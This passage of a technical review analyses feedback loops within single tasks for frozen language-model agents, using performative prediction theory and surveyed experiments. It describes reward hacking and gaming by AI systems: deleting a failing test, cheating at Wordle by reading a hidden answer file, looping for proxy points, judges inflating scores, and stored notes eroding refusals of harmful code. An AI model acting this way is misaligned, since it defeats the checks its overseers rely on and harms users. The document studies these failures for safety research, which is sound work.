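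Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend: people felt less understood each week, whichever version of the chatbot they used. The results could differ because Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness instead of agreement and assigned some participants to discuss politics. In both trials, people kept the same chatbot throughout, so their later ratings reflect both how they had changed and how they felt about a familiar product. As with social media feeds, giving everyone the same new version at the end would have helped to separate these effects.

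## Feedback loops within a single task

A language model's behaviour can drift during a single task, without retraining, because the responses to its earlier outputs become part of the text it reads next. For example, the social-media agent in the first section reads the replies to each post before it drafts the next.

Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The model reads the context cₜ and writes an output yₜ. The parameters θ determine how likely each output is.
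2. The world returns a response oₜ, which depends on yₜ and on the world's current state. The output may also change that state.
3. The system builds the next context, cₜ₊₁, from cₜ, yₜ and oₜ, by adding the new text or by rewriting a summary.

The model's parameters θ stay the same throughout the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loop in reinforcement learning terms. The frozen model is the policy, the context window is the state, and anything that looks like learning is text accumulating in the context. A badly specified check can still lead to reward hacking, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test so that the test suite passes.

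In-context reward hacking can occur only when a model's output affects the feedback it receives and that feedback affects its next output. It also needs a score that leaves out something people care about.

The theorems about retraining don't cover feedback within a single task as they stand, because they are about whether a sequence of models converges. Here the developer deploys one model, and each case drawn from D(θ) is a complete task, including every context, output and response, so the loop runs inside a single case. If the loss depends only on replies to the model's posts, the model can be performatively stable even though its posts become abusive in every task.

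### Treating the context as the deployed parameter

One way to adapt the theory is to treat the context, or the agent's stored notes, as the deployed parameters. Each round deploys a context, collects the world's response and produces a new context. The convergence theorem relies on a strongly convex loss. A language model doesn't minimize such a loss when it rewrites its notes, so Banach's fixed-point theorem is the only part of the proof that carries over. By that theorem, if every round brings any two contexts closer together by at least a fixed factor, the loop converges to the same context wherever it starts.

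Suppose p measures how provocative the agent's posts are, and that without feedback the agent writes at a level of m = 0.5. Each unit of provocation brings 25 extra replies, and each extra reply makes the next post 0.02 units more provocative. Multiplying the two gives k = 0.5, and

p_next = m + kp.

If the agent reacts more strongly, by 0.048 units per reply, k is 1.2.

| Post | p with k = 0.5 | p with k = 1.2 |
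|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 12.98 |
| Limit | 1 | none |

The audience and the agent determine k together. Halving the agent's reaction to replies would reduce k from 1.2 to 0.6, and provocation would settle at 1.25. But a loop that settles can still do harm. At k = 0.9, provocation settles at 5, ten times its level without feedback.

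For real text, k is unknown and depends on how one measures the distance between texts. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, had a small DeepSeek model rewrite a sentence about music 50 times, using each version as the next input. When the prompt asked for slightly more natural wording with the same meaning, similarity between successive versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Another prompt asked the model to summarize the text and negate its main idea. Similarity between successive versions then mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and no stable cluster of meanings formed.

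The prompt clearly matters, although a loop that has to negate its own output could hardly stop changing. It is less clear whether the rewording loop contracts. Contraction means that different starting points move closer together, and Tacheny started both loops from the same sentence. A loop that returned every text unchanged would look stable in this experiment, yet it would never bring two different texts closer. The model also read only its own output, so nothing outside it could respond. Tacheny acknowledges that classical stability theorems assume conditions that no one can verify for loops driven by prompts.

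### A world with memory

The replies to a post may depend on what earlier posts have led followers to expect. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend performative prediction to such cases. They replace D(θ) with a transition map,

next d = Tr(d; θ),

where d is the current data distribution. In one of their examples, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards D(θ) each round. In another, some groups react to older models because they learn about new ones late. The map has a *joint sensitivity* of ε if moving d by one unit, or θ by one unit, moves the next distribution by at most ε.

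If ε is below one and the developer keeps deploying the same θ, the distribution converges to the same limit wherever it starts. This result fits a frozen agent best because it involves no retraining and so needs no assumptions about the loss. It uses the same fixed-point argument as the provocation example, with ε in place of k.

For an agent, d has to describe everything that carries over from one round to the next, including the context. If it does, and the rules of the world stay the same, the current state determines the probabilities of the next one, so a transition map exists. The condition on ε is harder to meet. An agent that keeps its whole history in its context never loses its first instruction, so two runs with different first instructions never reach the same context. The posts from the two runs might still become alike, but showing this requires measuring the distance between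 behaviours instead of texts. The task may also end before the loop settles. With ε at 0.9, more than a third of the initial distance can remain after ten rounds.

A world that settles under a frozen model can become unstable when retraining resumes. Brown and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below one, where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity constants from the original convergence theorem. In their example, β equals γ, the state d becomes 1 + εd + εθ in the next round, and retraining sets θ to the latest d. At ε = 0.75, d settles at 10 if the model is frozen at θ = 2. Retraining every round multiplies each change in d by 1.5, so the loop never settles. Because each state depends on the previous one, the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is also looser by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), which is four when ε = 0.75.

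The researchers warn that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone determine how sensitive it is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* requires no limit on sensitivity, even when data depend on every past model. But its guarantee comes from the algorithm that updates the models, and a frozen agent has no such algorithm.

### Policies that change the rules of their environment

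In an ordinary Markov decision process, actions change the state, but the transition probabilities and the reward function stay fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both depend on the deployed policy. For example, a self-driving car's policy may change how pedestrians behave around the car.

Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π, π), and performatively stable if no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward in the environment that π produces.

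The researchers show the difference with a choice between two actions, A and B. If a policy takes A with probability q, then A earns 1/2 − εq and B earns 1/2 + εq, for a small positive ε. Always taking B is stable, because both actions then earn 1/2. Taking A a quarter of the time raises the average reward to 1/2 + ε/8, because it makes B more rewarding. But B then earns more than A, so a learner that treated the environment as fixed would stop taking A and lose the gain.

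Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated re-optimization converges when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They also require limits, ε_r and ε_p, on how far the rewards and transitions move when the policy visits states and takes actions with different frequencies. Finally, they subtract a penalty on the squares of these frequencies, whose weight λ must satisfy

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

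where S is the number of states and γ the discount factor. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be almost two million. If each step earns at most one point, the total discounted reward is at most ten. At that weight the penalty overwhelms the reward, and the resulting policy mostly spreads its visits as evenly as it can. This is a worst-case bound, so a smaller penalty may work in practice.

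Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) describes states by their features instead of listing them. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about finding an algorithm that reaches the optimal policy, not just a stable one.

A frozen agent doesn't re-optimize its policy, so a single task contains no sequence of policies that could converge. The number of states is finite but enormous, since a context of just 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible values.

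The theory fits better when something around the frozen model learns. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes an outer policy that picks one of 729 combinations of prompt style, memory, planning and other settings for each task, while the model's parameters θ never change. If a developer kept re-optimizing this policy on the results of its own choices, there would be real rounds of optimization and a manageable number of actions, but the sensitivities would still be unknown.

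| Result | Premises | What a frozen agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point theorem for contexts | Each round brings any two contexts closer by a fixed factor | Unknown, and depends on the measure of distance |
| World with memory, one model | An unchanging transition map with ε below one | The map, if d covers everything that carries over and the world's rules stay fixed; ε is unknown |
| World with memory, retraining | As above, plus a smooth and strongly convex loss, refitting every round, and ε(1 + β/γ) below one | No refitting takes place |
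| Performative reinforcement learning | Finite states and actions, limited sensitivity, a large penalty, re-optimization every round | Finite states and actions only; the sensitivities are unknown |

### Cutting the link during use

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering compares the policy a system learned with the one it would have learned if it could not affect users. If the model was not trained in the loop, the two policies are the same, so the comparison detects no tampering even if the agent's posts become abusive. For an equivalent test of a frozen model, a researcher can cut any of several causal links in the loop while the model is in use.

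| Link to cut | Method | What a change in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| Output to feedback | Show the agent responses to a fixed baseline post, whatever it writes | The agent's influence on its own feedback matters |
| Feedback to context | Leave the responses out of the context | The agent reacts to feedback, whatever its source |
| Output to user state | Bring in a fresh user each round but keep the context | The behaviour depends on changes in the user |

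In the provocation example with k = 0.5, the agent's provocation level settles at 1 when the loop is intact. The agent writes at 0.75 if it sees only the replies to a baseline post with p = 0.5, and at 0.5 if it sees no replies. If the researcher instead copied the replies from another run of the same agent that had already settled, those replies would reflect a provocation level of 1, and the agent reading them would also write at 1. The loop would then seem to make no difference, although it had caused the rise in both runs.

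If provocation rises only when the link is intact, the loop causes the rise, but the test doesn't show why the agent becomes more provocative. The agent may be following its instruction to increase engagement, or using a strategy it learned in training. It may also just be continuing the pattern of increasingly sharp posts in its context. Getting more replies can't reinforce a frozen model's behaviour during the task, because replies don't update the model.

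Cutting the link during use can also miss tampering that a model learned during training. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage harmful actions did so in their first reply, before any feedback arrived. Researchers still need to compare training with and without the link to find out whether influence on users shaped that behaviour.

### A model that grades its own essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that included something close to this test. One copy of a model edited an essay while another copy, following the same written criteria, scored it from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The researchers started with 23 college application essays and ran five rounds of editing. The editor and the scorer each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92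 series of essays per model. Three people graded each essay, and no grader saw two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. Both sets of scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now very old, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often current models behave this way.

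The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the conversation, and these scores were close to the human ones. When the editing copy and the judging copy saw different numbers of previous rounds, the gap between the judge and the human graders was no longer statistically significant. But with only 23 essays per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies shared the same weaknesses, so editing moved towards essays that both overrated. The separate scores count against this explanation, because if the essays had exploited a weakness in GPT-3.5 itself, a copy that read them without the conversation should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the conversation inflated the judge's scores, perhaps because the judge could see that the author had taken its advice. This is still a failure of feedback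 within the context, but a developer could reduce it just by giving the judge a fresh context each time.

### Selecting outputs and repairing instructions

A system can also exploit a proxy by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that average true quality changes in one of four ways as the number of candidates, n, increases. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem requires that a larger n always makes higher-scoring outputs relatively more likely, as choosing the best of n does.

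Suppose the proxy ranks answers from 0 to 1, with every rank equally likely. True quality equals the rank up to 0.9, but the top tenth are worthless answers that the proxy overrates. The chance that all n candidates rank below u is uⁿ, so the highest-ranked candidate has an average true quality of 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1).

| Candidates, n | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
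| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Quality peaks at three candidates. Khalaf and colleagues call this turning point the *hacking threshold* and give a method for finding it from a sample of answers with known true quality. In one of their tests, the proxy disagreed with true quality only in the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Even so, with about 50 or more candidates, a well-tuned softer selection rule gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top scorer.

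The claim that reward hacking is inevitable overstates the theorem behind it, which also allows steady improvement. In Wahi's simple example, a proxy adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly despite its wrong scores, so selecting answers by their proxy scores never lowers average quality.

The theorem also assumes a fixed model and scorer. An agent that redrafts after reading replies selects for high scores too, but its drafts depend on earlier replies and its audience may change. Quality could then change direction more than once, and a threshold that a developer measured at the start could become outdated.

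Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tries to repair the instructions instead. The model writes an answer, explains why it is good by the given criteria, rewrites the criteria to remove any loophole, and answers again. To test this, Gallego planted a fake grading rule that gave full marks to any text containing one arbitrary word. Across five models, 59% of first answers contained the word, but 3.2% did after the rewrite. Telling the models not to exploit the criteria left the rate at about 42%. In a coding test with two agents and eight tasks each, the rate fell from 69% to zero.

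These results concern flawed instructions more than feedback loops, since nothing outside the model responded to its answers. In the coding test, the planted text contained an instruction to end everything the agent wrote with a question, so some of the "hacking" was the agent following that instruction. The method might help the social-media agent by adding "without abusing anyone" to its instructions, but only if the model identifies what those instructions leave out.

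### Agents that keep their feedback

Stored notes carry feedback from one task to the next. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a model judge's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by giving them records of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings offered a refund that no one had asked for. In another, an agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Leading models took such harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, but in none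 without the stored records.

This comparison removes the link from feedback to context, and its result is unusually clear. It doesn't test the other half of the loop, in which the agents' actions produce the feedback, because the researchers wrote the records themselves. They report similar results when agents interacted with simulated users, but rely mainly on the written cases because these were easier to control.

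An agent's notes can also weaken its safeguards when no flawed score is involved. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarize strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

Agents may also need several attempts to discover an exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave agents text games and a simulated file system with planted ways to cheat, so that a program could detect cheating. In one experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, 20 times each, and remembered the earlier games. They often played several games before first opening a hidden file with the answer. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

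Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", but there are simpler explanations. Once a model has found the file, it can use its location again, and some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete the record of the first cheat from the context, or tell another agent where the file is without showing it any cheating. The game doesn't adapt to the player, so the experiment shows that accumulated context affects the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent changed its environment.

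Wrong feedback can also mislead an agent that cannot tamper with its tests. Chen and colleagues gave coding models incorrect test results and found that even the latest models often changed their programs to match those results. Training on such misleading examples helped only partly.

Some apparent hacking is just a poor strategy, even for raising the proxy score. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), untrained agents moved around small grids drawn in text. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stopped following the course and stepped back and forth between two cells to collect points, even after noting that it was doing so. It earned 9.4 points on the visible proxy score, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.1. The prompts also didn't say what the task was, and telling another Qwen model to complete laps improved its hidden safety score from −9 to 22.

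A tomato-watering task gives clearer evidence of a gap between a proxy score and the intended result. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score but only 3.4 on the hidden score, which measured the intended result. Çağatan and Zhao limited the agents' histories to four steps and didn't compare runs with and without feedback, so this gap may not come from the feedback loop.

### Why fixed datasets miss the loop

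When a model is evaluated on a fixed dataset, the contexts are set in advance, so its answers don't affect the next context. In the provocation example, a dataset of first posts gives a result of 0.5 for both the agent with k = 0.5 and the agent with k = 1.2. If the dataset also includes recorded replies to a baseline post, the results differ slightly, at 0.75 and 1.1. By the tenth post in a live loop, they would be 1 and 13.

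Recorded replies can show how strongly feedback affects the agent but not how strongly the agent affects the feedback, so we can't calculate k, the product of the two, from them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a system once it is deployed, and that standard benchmarks ignore this. In the paper's example, reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables, restaurants respond by overbooking, and people can't get a table even though some are empty. The paper calls for tests in which the other parties adapt.

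Such a *closed-loop evaluation* lets each output shape the next context. It should run both the intact loop and a version with a link cut, and it needs a measure of quality that the agent can't see. It also has to run long enough for differences between loops to show. Starting from m = 0.5, loops with k at 0.95 and 1.05 reach 1.43 and 1.58 by the third post, a difference that a noisy test could easily miss. The first eventually settles at 10, while the second grows without limit. Roth and colleagues used only three games per run in their main comparison of models, so they may have missed cheating that starts later.

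The main difficulty is that the experiment needs an audience, and researchers who simulate one also choose how strongly it reacts, as in the recommender experiments. They can partly avoid this by measuring the agent alone and calculating how strongly an audience would have to react to make the loop unstable. For example, an agent that becomes 0.048 units more provocative per reply escalates without limit only if each unit of provocation brings at least 21 extra replies. Researchers can then use records from real platforms to judge whether that is plausible.
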